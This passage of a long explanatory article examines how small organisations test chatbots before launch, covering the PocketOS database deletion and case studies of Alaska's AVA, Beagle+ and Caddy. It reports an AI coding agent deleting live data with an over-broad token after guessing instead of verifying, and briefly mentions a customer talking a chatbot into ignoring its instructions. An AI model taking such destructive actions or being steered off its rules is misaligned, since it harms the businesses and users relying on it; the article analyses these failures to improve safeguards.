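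Crane got the data back the next day. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his staff restored the database within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane. By then the disruption had lasted about 30 hours. Most small customers can't count on the head of their hosting company to step in.

Crane and Cooper disagreed about who was to blame. Crane objected that Railway's system had not required confirmation. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions and used an old route into the system. Both descriptions are accurate. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, explained that a person who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions made by a program had no such delay. Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to those deletions.

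When Crane confronted the agent, it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. A language model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the account is generated text like any other output. The agent's permissions are better evidence, because an employee who made a mistake with the same token could have done the same damage.

| Part of the set-up | At PocketOS | A safer arrangement |
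|---|---|---|
| Token | Made for domain work, but could delete live data | One token per task, with access to the practice copy only |
| Delete order | Took effect at once | A delay, or a confirmation that the agent cannot give itself |
| Backups | On the same volume as the live data | A second copy in an account the agent cannot reach |
| Recovery | Newest copy Crane could recover was three months old | A practice restore every month or so |

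For a small firm, these checks belong in the launch decision along with the test questions. An owner with little technical knowledge can ask the vendor what the agent can delete, change or spend. The owner can also have someone try to restore last night's backup, because a firm that can't do this under normal conditions won't manage it in an emergency.

A chatbot that tells customers where their parcel is needs permission to read orders, but not to edit them. One that issues refunds needs a limit, say $50 per customer, which the payment system has to enforce. Writing the limit into the chatbot's instructions isn't enough, because a determined customer may persuade the chatbot to ignore them, as Bakke did.

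### When a fast launch makes sense

There's a good case for launching quickly. Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot answers 20 questions a day about opening hours and stock, which saves the owner an hour of work, worth $30. If it gets one answer in 50 wrong and each mistake costs the shop $10 in goodwill, the errors cost $4 a day. Delaying the launch by a month to write a long test set would cost her more than the errors would. She can also correct most mistakes the day she hears about them.

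Suppose the chatbot can also discuss prices, and one question in 2,000 leads to a mistake that costs $7,000, as the one in Toronto did. At 20 questions a day, that is one such mistake every 100 days on average, or $70 a day, and the chatbot loses money. The owner would probably see nothing wrong for the first two or three months and might well conclude that her quick launch had worked.

Quick correction also depends on somebody noticing the error. Cursor learned of its error fast because its customers are programmers who complain in public. Air Canada took nearly three months to admit its chatbot's error to Moffatt, even though he had kept a screenshot and wrote repeatedly. A patient who books a treatment because a chatbot called the doctor a specialist may never find out that this was wrong. The argument that the stakes are low also fails once the software can delete the only copy of something.

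The owner can launch the chatbot this week, instead of testing it for a month, if she lets it answer freely only about hours, directions and stock. It can send questions about prices, refunds, guarantees and qualifications to a person or answer them with fixed text she wrote herself. Before launch, she can spend an hour asking it the second kind of question, politely and then rudely, to check that it handles them this way. For the first few weeks she should read every conversation, which takes only a few minutes at 20 questions a day.

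## Alaska's court chatbot: more than a year of testing and a narrower promise

The Alaska Court System's chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), covers *probate*, the court process for transferring a dead person's property to the people who should receive it. The court couldn't start with easy questions, as a shop could with opening hours and stock, because even the simplest questions about a dead relative's estate are legal ones. Tom Martin, a lawyer who runs the legal technology company LawDroid, built AVA with a grant and advice from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that works with courts across the United States. The court planned a three-month project but spent well over fifteen months on it before launching AVA in January 2026. By then it had dropped its original aim of matching the help its own staff give.

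### What probate is and what a wrong answer can cost

When someone dies, some of their property, such as life insurance with a named beneficiary, passes to a new owner without a court case. For much of the rest, the court appoints a *personal representative*, usually a relative or friend, who gathers the property, pays debts and taxes, and hands over what remains. According to the Alaska Court System's *Background Information about Probate*, the process usually takes six months to a year and often longer, and the personal representative doesn't need a lawyer.

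The expensive mistakes mostly concern debts. The Alaska Court System's *Debts and Creditors* explains that if an estate can't pay everyone, the personal representative must pay creditors in a fixed order. Suppose a man with no spouse or children dies, and his sister, as personal representative, has $60,000 from the sale of his cabin after probate costs. He owed $30,000 on credit cards and $40,000 to the hospital that treated his last illness, and his funeral cost $10,000. She must pay for the funeral first and then pay the hospital, which leaves $10,000 for the card companies. If a chatbot's answer leads her to pay the cards in full first, she has $30,000 left for the other $50,000 in bills, and she may have to pay the missing $20,000 herself.

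State law limits this liability. Under the Alaska Statutes' *Payment of claims* (2023), she is liable if her negligence or wilful fault deprived another creditor of its place in the payment order. She can also be liable without negligence if she paid before the four-month period for claims ended and didn't secure a way to get the money back. Relatives, like anyone else who receives property by mistake, may have to return it, or its value if they have sold it, according to the Alaska Court System's *Distribution of Estate Assets*.

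Other errors waste time instead of money. The Alaska Court System's *Types of Probate* describes a sworn form that lets some families avoid a court case. One condition is that the dead person's vehicles were worth no more than $100,000, but boats and snow machines don't count as vehicles and probably fall under the $50,000 limit for other belongings. A chatbot that left out this detail could lead someone who inherits a $60,000 fishing boat to use the form when they probably don't qualify.

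### From a three-month plan to a January launch

Court employees in Alaska already run a free helpline for family law. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, wanted a low-cost equivalent for probate. She told NBC News that the goal was to replicate what a human facilitator does, so that people could describe their situation and get help with it (*Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly*, 2026). Distance makes such a service attractive. Chief Justice Susan Carney told the legislature that most of Alaska's 38 court locations are off the road system (Carney (2026), in *State of the Judiciary Address*).

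The project must have begun by about October 2024, since NCSC consultant Aubrie Souza said in early January 2026 that it had run for "well over a year and three months". According to *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025), AVA was already in its final testing phase in February 2025. That phase lasted another eleven months.

Souza attributed the delay to the care needed to get AVA right. NCSC gives the same explanation on its website, crediting its "deliberate, standards-driven approach", but it paid for the early work and has an interest in explaining the delay this way. Marz was blunter, calling the work "so very labor-intensive", which suggests that the original plan badly underestimated the labor involved.

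Marz usually prefers to release a basic version of new technology and improve it later, an approach similar to the one New York's mayor defended with MyCity. She made an exception for AVA because people would act on its answers and could suffer real harm. "With a project like this, we need to be 100% accurate," she told NBC News.

The delay also left people without lawyers to work from the court's web pages for the extra year, and some of them will have misread the rules about creditors. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens, so we can't tell whether the delay prevented more mistakes than it allowed. Waiting was still reasonable, because the pages are detailed and clear, and people could keep using them during the testing.

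### What the testers found

The team had told AVA to use only its own collection of probate material, but when testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, though the state has none. Souza said the team had trouble with hallucinations whichever model it used.

The model may have fallen back on its training text, which is also a possible cause of New York's errors. Nearly every other state has a law school, so advice to contact one is common in such text. Anyone who followed this advice would have wasted some time. But the same process could produce a deadline from another state's probate law, which would look normal to the reader.

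AVA also drew wrong legal conclusions from its material, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, a summary of an NCSC webinar. The court's legal team had turned its guidance into question-and-answer pairs by hand and vetted everything AVA could refer to. A lawyer can therefore check every pair before the model uses it, but the model can still combine two correct pairs into a wrong answer. The summary also notes that this approach takes more manual work to maintain.

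User testing revealed a problem that accuracy checks would have missed. Early versions of AVA offered condolences, which irritated people who had recently lost someone. They had already heard condolences from everyone they knew and wanted to get on with the paperwork, so the team removed most of the sympathetic language.

In early 2025 the team was also comparing OpenAI's GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now several generations old, on accuracy and tone. Martin told NBC News that some models follow rules well while others "want to prove that they're the smartest guy in the room". The second kind is a poor choice for a court, even if it has more legal knowledge, because it is more likely to go beyond the approved material. Comparing more models adds work, though, because someone has to grade a full set of answers from each one.

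### Why 91 questions became 16

The team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about probate. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, staff put each question to AVA, recorded the answer, and judged its accuracy and clarity, and LawDroid then adjusted the system. They then repeated the process. Jeannie Sato, the court's director of access to justice services, told NBC News that running and grading the full list took too long because people had to review the answers.

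Running the test questions through the chatbot cost almost nothing. Martin said 20 queries cost about 11 cents in one configuration, so all 91 would cost about 50 cents. The court hasn't published the cost of its graders' time, but it was probably much higher. If a staff attorney needs ten minutes to check an answer against the court's guidance, including for omissions, 91 answers would take about 15 hours. At $60 an hour, one round with one model would cost $910. Sixteen answers would take under three hours and cost $160.

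Grading was only part of the staff's work. A second article by Runyon, also titled *Chatbots for justice* (2025), describes a team of the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff attorneys, and says such a project often takes about 30% of each member's time. For five people, that is one and a half full-time jobs. Assuming $100,000 a year per full-time job, the planned three months would have cost about $37,500 in staff time, and fifteen months about $187,500 if the team kept up that pace, which it may not have. Even so, a charity that budgets only for the software will leave out most of the cost.

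Sato said the shorter list combined questions AVA had got wrong, complicated questions, and basic ones people would probably ask often. Court Leader's Advantage published both lists, but their lengths don't quite match the descriptions of them. The podcast's page gives the short list as 15 questions, but the short version of *AVA Test Questions* (2026) has 16. The long version has 89, and two of those appear twice word for word.

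The long list is a good model for anyone writing a test set. It has spelling mistakes, missing details and problems specific to Alaska, such as whether an estate can lease out a fishing permit. Some questions come in pairs that differ by a word, such as how to sell "my mom's house" and how to sell "my dead mom's house". Such pairs can reveal whether a small change in wording changes the answer, a fault that auditors found in New York's chatbot. The list also includes entries outside probate, apparently on purpose, such as "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me."

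The 16 questions on the short list are all about estates. Two ask which bills and which creditors to pay first, so the list covers the mistake most likely to cost a family money. But it has no questions about fishing permits, requests for representation or domestic violence.

### What sixteen correct answers would show

Suppose AVA answers all 16 questions correctly. How often might it still be wrong with the public?

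If the questions were a random sample of what people ask, a chatbot with a true error rate of p would have a 1 − p chance of getting each one right and a (1 − p)^n chance of getting all n right. The *95% upper bound* is the error rate at which such a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 17% for 16 questions.

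The table also shows how easily a chatbot that gets one question in twenty wrong could pass. The middle row uses 42 questions, the size of the test set for Beagle+, a Canadian charity's chatbot.

| Random questions, all answered correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of a perfect score if the true error rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 44% |
| 42 | 7% | 12% |
| 91 | 3% | 1% |

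A chatbot that answered all 16 random questions correctly could therefore still get one in six wrong in general. A single mistake would raise the upper bound on its error rate to about 26%, compared with about 5% for one mistake in 91 questions. Adding questions lowers the bound but never brings it to zero, so no number of them could establish the 100% accuracy that Marz wanted.

Alaska's questions weren't a random sample, so even the 17% figure doesn't apply to them. The team deliberately included questions that AVA had already failed and others that the team considered complicated. These are probably harder than average, which would make the test too pessimistic. But LawDroid had also adjusted AVA after seeing its answers to the team's questions, which would make the test too optimistic about how AVA handles new ones. Nobody can tell from the scores which effect is larger.

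The same objection applies to the original 91 questions. Staff wrote them to cover many topics, so a rare question about a Vietnam veteran's land allotment counts as much as one about finding a will. If the public asks about wills a hundred times as often, the share of test questions AVA gets right isn't the same as the share of users who get a right answer. The longer list's real advantage was that it covered more topics.

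### Rechecking when the model changes

The short list is much better suited to checking whether an update has broken something. Software developers do this with a *regression test*, running the same checks after every change and comparing the results. If AVA gave the correct order of creditors on Monday and the wrong one after Tuesday's update, the court knows without a random sample that it has a fault to fix. Choosing questions AVA has failed before makes sense for this purpose, because an old fault can return when someone rewrites the instructions or switches models.

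AVA will need this test regularly. Martin told NBC News that the team expects to update the instructions or the model as new models come out and suppliers retire old ones. Each model change would also make earlier estimates of AVA's error rate out of date.

Asking each question once can miss an intermittent fault. If AVA gets the order of creditors wrong one time in four, asking once will miss the problem 75% of the time, while asking five times will miss it 24% of the time (0.75^5). Asking every question five times would bring the grading back up to 80 answers. Repeating only the two questions about bills and creditors would take less time, adding eight answers, or about an hour and twenty minutes of grading at the rate assumed above.

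The published short list also omits "Where do I get legal help?", the question that produced the invented law school, and so does the long list. The team may check it separately. Adding it, along with "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me", would take very little time because the grader needs no knowledge of probate. They only need to check that AVA recommends real services, says it can't represent anyone, and directs a person in danger to help.

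### The service the court launched

Narrowing the promises made about a system is itself a launch decision. Marz said the court was no longer confident that a chatbot could do what its human facilitators do, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete, though she hoped better models would change this. AVA had covered probate from the start and still did, but the court no longer promised that it would help with a person's own situation.

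The Alaska Court System says on its *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page that AVA can describe types of probate, the duties of a personal representative, and the forms people may need. It can't give legal advice, tell users what to do in their case, predict the outcome, review a document, or answer questions about other kinds of cases or other states' laws. AVA is free and available at any hour, and users must read and accept some information before they start.

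This is easier to test than the original idea. The webinar summary describes an earlier version of AVA that responded to "Do I need to go to court?" by asking about the estate's value and the type of probate. Three follow-up questions with three possible replies each produce 27 conversations, and a lawyer would have to check the outcome of each one. If AVA only has to explain the court's guidance, a grader can compare its answer with the relevant page.

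Even with the narrower promise, people still want to know what to do. A grieving sister with a pile of bills who asks "Which creditors do I pay first?" is likely to treat the reply as an instruction. The court warns that AVA may make mistakes and tells users to check its answers. New York gave similar advice, but its chatbot often provided no links. AVA's answers link to the court pages it relied on, so a user who doubts an answer about creditors can go straight to the official list. This gives the warning a realistic chance of working, at least for users who follow the links.

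The page also says that AVA provides information only from the court's own web pages, which is harder to defend. The team designed AVA to work that way, but the answer about the law school came from a system with the same restriction. It would be more accurate to say that the team has instructed AVA to use only those pages and that AVA may sometimes fail to do so.

The court tells users not to enter names, addresses, bank details or other personal information, and says it keeps transcripts. Leaving out a name may not be enough in a small community, where a question about a brother, a will and a particular fishing boat could identify a family. The court needs the transcripts to find errors, so the sensible precaution is to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. The page doesn't give a retention period.

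AVA was still on the court's website in May 2026. The court doesn't appear to have published how many people have used it, how often its answers were wrong, or its score on the last test before launch. The court has said outside organizations might audit the answers and publish a report. The auditors could grade AVA's answers to a random sample of real questions from the transcripts, as New York could have done with its chatbot. Grading 91 answers would take about two working days, and if all of them were right, the 3% bound on the error rate would then apply.

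## Beagle+: a charity that held its chatbot back until it passed its tests

People's Law School, a charity in British Columbia, Canada, built a chatbot called Beagle+ for everyday legal problems across the province, a broader scope than that of the Alaska court's chatbot, which was limited to probate. Beagle+ opened to the public in February 2024, ten months after an early version scored 70% for accuracy. The charity says accuracy reached 99% before launch, and it has published its test questions and the scores of seven early versions so outsiders can examine that claim.

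### The charity and its first chatbot

Law students at the University of British Columbia founded People's Law School in 1972 (People's Law School, *About*). The charity explains the law to the public for free, mostly through two websites. Staff write the pages and volunteer lawyers check them for accuracy (People's Law School, *Beagle+*). An outside company, Tangowork, leads the technical work on the chatbot.

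Like the original version of Tessa, the first Beagle, launched in 2020, could send only replies that people had written in advance. Tangowork's founder, Chris McGrath, explained in an article for the software company Contentful (2021) that if someone typed "i got laid off", the software matched the message to a label for layoffs and fetched the reply stored under that label. The charity's lawyers had spent several months writing more than 3,000 replies on 71 topics. The same text appeared on the website, so staff had to edit it only once when the law changed.

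Beagle+ writes its own answers, using retrieval-augmented generation over the charity's web pages. The old chatbot had left the charity with checked text for Beagle+ to draw on and a record of what people in the province ask, both of which most organizations lack when they launch a first chatbot.

### Three decisions not to launch

People's Law School's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* (2025) gives this record:

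| Date | Reported accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 70% | Don't launch |
| October 2023 | 80% | Don't launch |
| December 2023 | 90% | Don't launch |
| February 2024 | 99% | Launch |

The charity wrote this a year after the launch, but an earlier document supports the order of events. *People's 2023 year in review* (2023), which People's Law School published on 22 December, reported that the charity had tested ten chatbot models that year and that Beagle+ would "launch soon". The release seems to have been quiet. The charity's post introducing the chatbot, *Our AI chatbot just got a lot smarter* (2024), appeared on 5 April, about two months after Beagle+ went live.

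Of these decisions, delaying the launch at 90% accuracy is the hardest to imagine another organization making. New York's auditors estimated the MyCity chatbot's accuracy at between 85% and 93% almost two years after its launch, though they measured accuracy differently than the charity did.

### How the charity built and graded its test

The test set had 42 questions, all from real people who had asked the old chatbot or contacted the charity in other ways. People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) says the team left out easy questions because generative chatbots almost always handle them well. It sorts the rest into five groups:

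| Type of question | Number | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, and answered very well on the websites | 8 | Whether the chatbot finds and uses a good page |
| On a topic the websites cover, but not answered there | 9 | Whether it stretches a related page too far |
| Not answered on the websites at all | 8 | Whether it admits that it has no material |
| Dependent on up-to-date law | 5 | Whether it repeats old law from its training |
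| From recent conversations with the old chatbot | 12 | Whether it copes with common problems |

The 17 questions that can't be answered from the websites are the most useful part of the design. Staff who write a test set from their own web pages will mostly ask questions that can be answered from those pages, and may miss invented answers like the login policy that Cursor's chatbot made up.

For each question, the charity wrote an ideal response and a list of points the response should include. Its published example concerns abuse of a power of attorney, a document that lets one person manage another's money or legal affairs. A simpler example is a question a user asked Beagle+ after launch. The user had paid a private seller $4,000 for a vehicle whose engine failed after two days. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory, the chatbot had repeated during development the common but false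 belief that private car sales are always final, which could lead a buyer to give up a valid claim. A good answer explains the options the buyer may have and links to the charity's page on problems with used cars. Beagle+'s reply followed that outline.

Three lawyers on the charity's team graded every answer for safety and value. For safety, they marked it safe, unsafe or very unsafe, depending on whether it was accurate on points that affect someone's rights or next steps. A slightly wrong agency name didn't make an answer unsafe. For value, they marked it very valuable, valuable or not valuable, depending on its tone and whether it helped the person act. Both grades are necessary because a chatbot that refused every question would be safe but useless.

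The graders worked for People's Law School, which wanted to launch the chatbot. It doesn't say whether the graders knew which version had written each answer. If they did, they may have graded the newer versions more generously.

### What the team changed between runs

The published runs took place over six weeks in autumn 2023. The team varied the model, the instructions, the amount of text the search step supplied, and the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

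| Date | Model | Instructions and settings | Safe | Unsafe | Very unsafe | Very valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | GPT-3.5 | First version, ten short passages | 35 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 October | GPT-4 | First version, three whole web pages | 37 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 October | GPT-3.5 | Second version, five short passages | 35 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 27 October | GPT-4 | Second version, five short passages | 41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
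| 3 November | GPT-4 | As above, with a lower temperature | 39 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 November | GPT-4 | Third version, original temperature | 40 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 November | GPT-4 Turbo | Third version, original temperature | 41 | 0 | 1 | 25 |

The second version of the instructions added "Think step-by-step". The third told the model to link to the charity's pages and write at a grade 8 level, suitable for readers aged about 13.

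The two runs on 27 October differed only in the model, and GPT-4 gave six more safe answers than GPT-3.5. GPT-4's rise from 37 to 41 safe answers is harder to explain, because the team had changed both the instructions and the passages. When the team lowered the temperature, the number of safe answers fell by two, which could easily be chance.

The chatbot became more helpful in November, when the number of very valuable answers rose from 1 to 25, but its safety did not improve after 27 October. A charity that looked only at accuracy might have launched it in October, when its answers were usually right but rarely very helpful.

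The number of safe answers also doesn't show how unsafe the others were. The 9 November version had one more safe answer than the 6 November version, but it also had a very unsafe one. A launch threshold can account for this by counting the grades separately, such as by allowing no very unsafe answers and at most two unsafe ones. Only the 6 November version would have met that threshold.

### Where 99% could have come from

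A single run of 42 questions can't produce a score of 99%, because one wrong answer gives 97.6% and none gives 100%. The earlier figures don't match the published runs either. The charity reports 80% for October and 90% for December, but its chatbot had already reached 98% on the safety grades on 27 October.

The charity may have pooled several runs, since it says it tested dozens of versions with the questions. One unsafe answer across two runs would leave 83 safe answers out of 84, or 98.8%. The charity may also have counted helpfulness as part of accuracy. On 9 November, 39 of the 42 answers (93%) were rated at least valuable, which is closer to the December figure.

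The 99% may instead have been measured after the launch. The article with the launch record also reports that lawyers judged 99% of the public's conversations legally accurate, and Runyon describes the figure as accuracy "in legal conversations". If the figure does date from after the launch, it is a good measure of how Beagle+ performed in use, but it can't have been the reason for launching. The launch record is still decent evidence that the charity tested the chatbot, found the results inadequate and waited. Other organizations shouldn't take the 99% as proof that a system can score that high on a test like this one.

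People's Law School says it held back until it was "very confident", but it doesn't name a score that it had committed to in advance. A team without a fixed threshold can persuade itself to launch when a funder gets impatient, though this team evidently didn't. Such a team can also stop testing after a lucky run. Suppose seven versions each have a true error rate of 7%. Each has about a 20% chance of getting at least 41 of 42 questions right, so the chance that at least one does is about 79% (1 − 0.8^7). This assumes that the runs are independent, which exaggerates the problem, because different versions often get the same questions wrong.

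Reusing the questions also creates the problem of *tuning to the test*. When developers read the wrong answers, adjust the system and run the same 42 questions again, the score rises partly because the system has improved and partly because they have fitted it to those questions. The published changes to the instructions were general, so they probably inflated the score less. Telling a model to write for 13-year-olds, for example, doesn't teach it the law on used cars. Adding a web page that answers a failed test question would inflate the score much more, because the system would still lack information on other subjects that people ask about and the websites don't cover.

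The usual remedy is a *holdout set*, questions that nobody looks at until the system is finished. The charity could have drawn 42 new questions from the old chatbot's conversations and graded the answers once, in January 2024. Even with a perfect score, the error rate could have been as high as 7% (see the section on Alaska's chatbot), but the system would not have been tuned to those questions.

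Publishing the questions and ideal answers could make the test less reliable, because developers of language models may since have used them as training text. A new model could then do well by reproducing memorized answers. The charity's digital lead, Drew Jackson, discussed this at a conference panel in January 2026. According to Citizen Portal's *Legal-tech panel lays out practical testing methods for AI* (2026), an AI-written summary of the session, the speakers advised keeping the main test set private where possible and using larger holdout samples.

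### Reading every conversation after launch

The best evidence about Beagle+ comes from its use by the public, who asked real questions in their own words. The charity's lawyers read every conversation from the first day and were still doing so in August 2025, according to People's Law School's *Beagle+ is generating attention* (2025). However, the charity was assessing its own chatbot, and no outside lawyer appears to have published a check.

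More than 6,000 people used Beagle+ in 2024, so a 1% fault rate means roughly 60 faulty conversations. The charity says it fixed the cause of every one. In about half the cases, staff changed or added to the web pages, then entered the same messages again and got excellent answers. In the others, they changed the chatbot's instructions. For example, Beagle+ now asks which level of court a case is in if the user hasn't made that clear. The repairs didn't help the people who had already read a wrong answer, and the charity probably couldn't contact them, because People's Law School's *People's Law wins innovation award* (2026) describes the service as anonymous.

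At five minutes each, reading all 550 conversations a month takes about 46 hours, which is manageable. But use has grown, and the total had passed 15,000 conversations by January 2026, according to the panel summary. The summary also describes a new arrangement: a language model grades the conversations and flags doubtful ones, and staff confirm or overrule its grades. The review takes about 0.4 of a full-time post.

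An automated grader may make the same mistakes as the chatbot. If both were trained on text stating that private car sales are final, the grader will pass the wrong answer and no lawyer will see it. Having lawyers read a random sample of the unflagged conversations would guard against that. The charity can also run the grader on its old conversations and count how many of the about 60 known faults it catches. Few small organizations could run this second check, because few have had lawyers read thousands of conversations.

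The charity has also changed the model behind Beagle+ several times, from GPT-4 at launch to ChatGPT-5.4 by 2026, so the 2023 scores are weak evidence of how well the current version performs.

### What ten months of waiting cost

Suppose a right answer does a user *b* units of good and a wrong one does *h* units of harm. If the only alternative is no help, a chatbot with accuracy *p* does more good than harm when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, which means *h* must be less than *p* / (1 − *p*) times *b*.

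| Accuracy | Launching beats no help if a wrong answer does less than |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 times the good of a right one |
| 80% | 4 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 99 times |

Waiting was clearly right for legal questions at 70% accuracy, but less clearly right at 90%. If Beagle+ had launched in December 2023 and attracted users at its later rate, about 1,100 people would have used it before February, with about 990 getting accurate answers and 110 getting inaccurate ones. Whether launching then would have done more good than harm depends on what they asked. Someone who misses a deadline to dispute an eviction may well lose more than nine times what another user gains from a clear explanation of severance pay.

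The people who waited also had other help. The old chatbot was still running in 2023, and the charity's websites had 1.2 million visits that year, so the delay was mostly an inconvenience. Waiting would be much worse for people who rely on an organization without a useful website.

Some advocates think legal organizations are too cautious about releasing AI tools. Markovich (2026), in *Scaling Justice*, quotes Demetrios Karis, an instructor at Bentley University, who compares withholding these tools from people without lawyers to withholding life-saving medicine because of its side effects. Markovich, who directs a trade association for legal technology, argues that organizations should compare a tool with what people would realistically use instead. That is the right comparison, and today the alternative is often a general-purpose chatbot.

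### What general chatbots told parents in Georgia

Georgia Appleseed, a legal nonprofit in the US state of Georgia, helps families whose children face suspension from school. Many parents who contact it have already asked a chatbot. One mother had asked ChatGPT about her son's ten-day suspension for fighting. It told her that the school had probably broken federal law by failing to test him for a learning disability, and it drafted a threatening letter. But she had never asked for a test, and nothing she had described required the school to offer one. She called the nonprofit instead of sending the letter, and her son was back at school the following week.

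In Georgia Appleseed's *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using*, Michael Waller describes putting four detailed scenarios to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A staff attorney, an advocate and an AI model graded the twelve answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Individual raters flagged five of the twelve as potentially harmful, because acting on them could cost a parent a legal right, cause a missed deadline or leave the family with a weaker case. Three of the five came from ChatGPT, one from Claude and one from Gemini.

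The chatbots' answers were clear and handled federal education law reasonably well. They rarely cited Georgia's own statutes or named local legal aid groups, and none of the chatbots consistently told parents to see a lawyer. A charity's chatbot can supply these things because it works from local pages and the charity's staff know where to refer people. Other research also suggests that the performance of general models varies by place. *Human-Centered AI R&D at ICAIL's Access to Justice Workshop* (Hagan, 2025) summarizes a study by Damian Curran and colleagues in which models made many errors on housing law in Sydney and did better on average with questions about Los Angeles.

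Twelve answers to four scenarios are too few to show how often these chatbots give harmful advice or which is safest. An answer was counted even if only one rater flagged it, and one of the raters was an AI model. Georgia Appleseed also has its own chatbot, Seedmore, but reports no scores for it on the same scenarios. The scenarios concerned school discipline in Georgia, not severance pay in British Columbia, so we can't infer from them how the people who waited for Beagle+ would have fared with ChatGPT in 2023.

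The charity could have checked whether its chatbot did better than a general one by giving the general chatbot the same 42 questions, but all seven published versions used the charity's own web pages. Any organization deciding whether to build a chatbot can make this comparison with one more round of grading. Markovich says current general models routinely beat well-funded legal chatbots built only a year or two earlier. If that holds for an organization's own questions, the organization may do more good by improving its web pages, which general chatbots can also use.

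### What another small organization could copy

The method takes little time or money to copy. One reviewer who spends ten minutes on each answer can grade 42 answers in seven hours, and saving each answer with the date, model and settings takes almost no work. Beagle+ cost less than $200 a month to run, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory. Runyon suggests a smaller team than Alaska's, with at least 30% of one person's time for content and review and 30% of another's for technical work.

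An organization could improve on Beagle+'s testing by setting the passing threshold before the first run and keeping a second set of questions for a final test. A charity in another jurisdiction can reuse many of the published questions, but it will need its own ideal answers because the law differs.

The content is much harder to copy. Each of the charity's texts goes through several drafts, a plain-language review and a check by an outside lawyer. The charity had been doing this for years before it tried a generative model, yet about half of the faults found after launch still originated in the web pages. An organization whose leaflets are out of date or contradict each other would have to fix them first.

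## Citizens Advice and Caddy: a supervisor approves every answer

Beagle+ answers the public directly, so People's Law School waited until it was very confident in the answers. Citizens Advice SORT, a charity serving Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford in Greater Manchester, started using its AI system, Caddy, even though about one in five of the draft answers wasn't good enough to pass on unchanged. Caddy writes drafts for the charity's advisers, and a supervisor checks each one before the adviser sees it. This is *human approval*, in which a person must accept or correct each AI answer before anyone uses it.

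SORT belongs to Citizens Advice, a network of about 250 local charities in England and Wales that give free advice on issues such as benefits, debt and housing. Its trainee advisers used to message a supervisor when a case was too hard. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* reports that rising demand overwhelmed the supervisors and left clients waiting.

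The charity built a prototype in about four weeks. A sturdier version took around a year because its developers had no direct funding and could spare only about two days a week, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy*, a Q&A with Stuart Pearson, the charity's head of innovation. The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), which builds AI tools for public services, joined in 2024 to help make a version that other offices could use.

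### What happens to one question

Suppose a woman phones because her energy supplier wants to fit a prepayment meter, and the trainee who takes the call doesn't know the rules. The trainee types a question to Caddy in the office's usual chat program. Caddy identifies the topic and searches the government's website and Citizens Advice's guidance for advisers. A language model then writes a draft answer with links to its sources.

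The draft goes to a supervisor, who has a thumbs-up button, a thumbs-down button and a box for edits. If the supervisor approves the draft, the trainee receives it along with anything the supervisor added. If the supervisor rejects it, the trainee sees only the supervisor's comments, according to i.AI's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*. The trainee then explains the answer in ordinary words to the woman, who never talks to Caddy directly.

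The supervisor knows the subject but hasn't heard the call. If the trainee forgets to mention that the woman has a newborn baby, the supervisor may approve an answer that fits the question but not her situation. The charity found that vague or incomplete questions were one cause of poor drafts. Another was that the two sources didn't always cover specialized benefit and debt cases.

Approval also has a regulatory purpose. Organizations that give immigration advice in the UK need accreditation, and Pearson told SCVO that Caddy complies because it never gives advice itself. A supervisor working under the charity's accreditation approves every answer.

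### What the trial found

i.AI ran a randomized trial in which some advisers had Caddy and a control group did not. The pilot covered six local offices and lasted four to six weeks, according to Stanford Law School. The results come from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, as UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports. The main findings also appear in i.AI's own short summary, *Caddy*.

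| Reported result | What the summaries leave out |
|---|---|
| 80% of drafts were good enough to pass on unrevised | Whether anyone other than the supervisors graded them |
| Caddy returned approved answers in about four minutes | How long the control group waited |
| Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice | The percentage in each group, and whether the advice was right |
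| They were 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem | The percentage in each group, and what happened to the clients |

A ratio of 1.5 could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The last result may also be weaker than it looks. According to i.AI's summary, advisers with Caddy were more likely to resolve clients' issues, but UKAuthority reports that they were more likely to say they could resolve them. If the figure is based on what advisers said, an adviser who confidently passed on a wrong answer would count as a success.

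i.AI does not appear to have published a full evaluation. Its post *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) links to an evaluation report on another of its tools, but for Caddy it offers only a page with "some details". The summaries don't give the number of advisers, the size of the control group, the margins of error or the method of assigning advisers to groups.

The method of assignment matters because, according to the same post, people in the control groups of i.AI's trials have borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool being tested. If that happened here, the trial would have understated Caddy's benefits. Assigning whole offices instead would make borrowing less likely, but six offices are too few for a reliable comparison, since one unusually good supervisor could change the result.

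The most serious omission is that none of the summaries reports how often a supervisor approved a wrong answer, which is the obvious risk with Caddy. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* tells evaluators to be clear about risks and unintended consequences.

### What fell to four minutes

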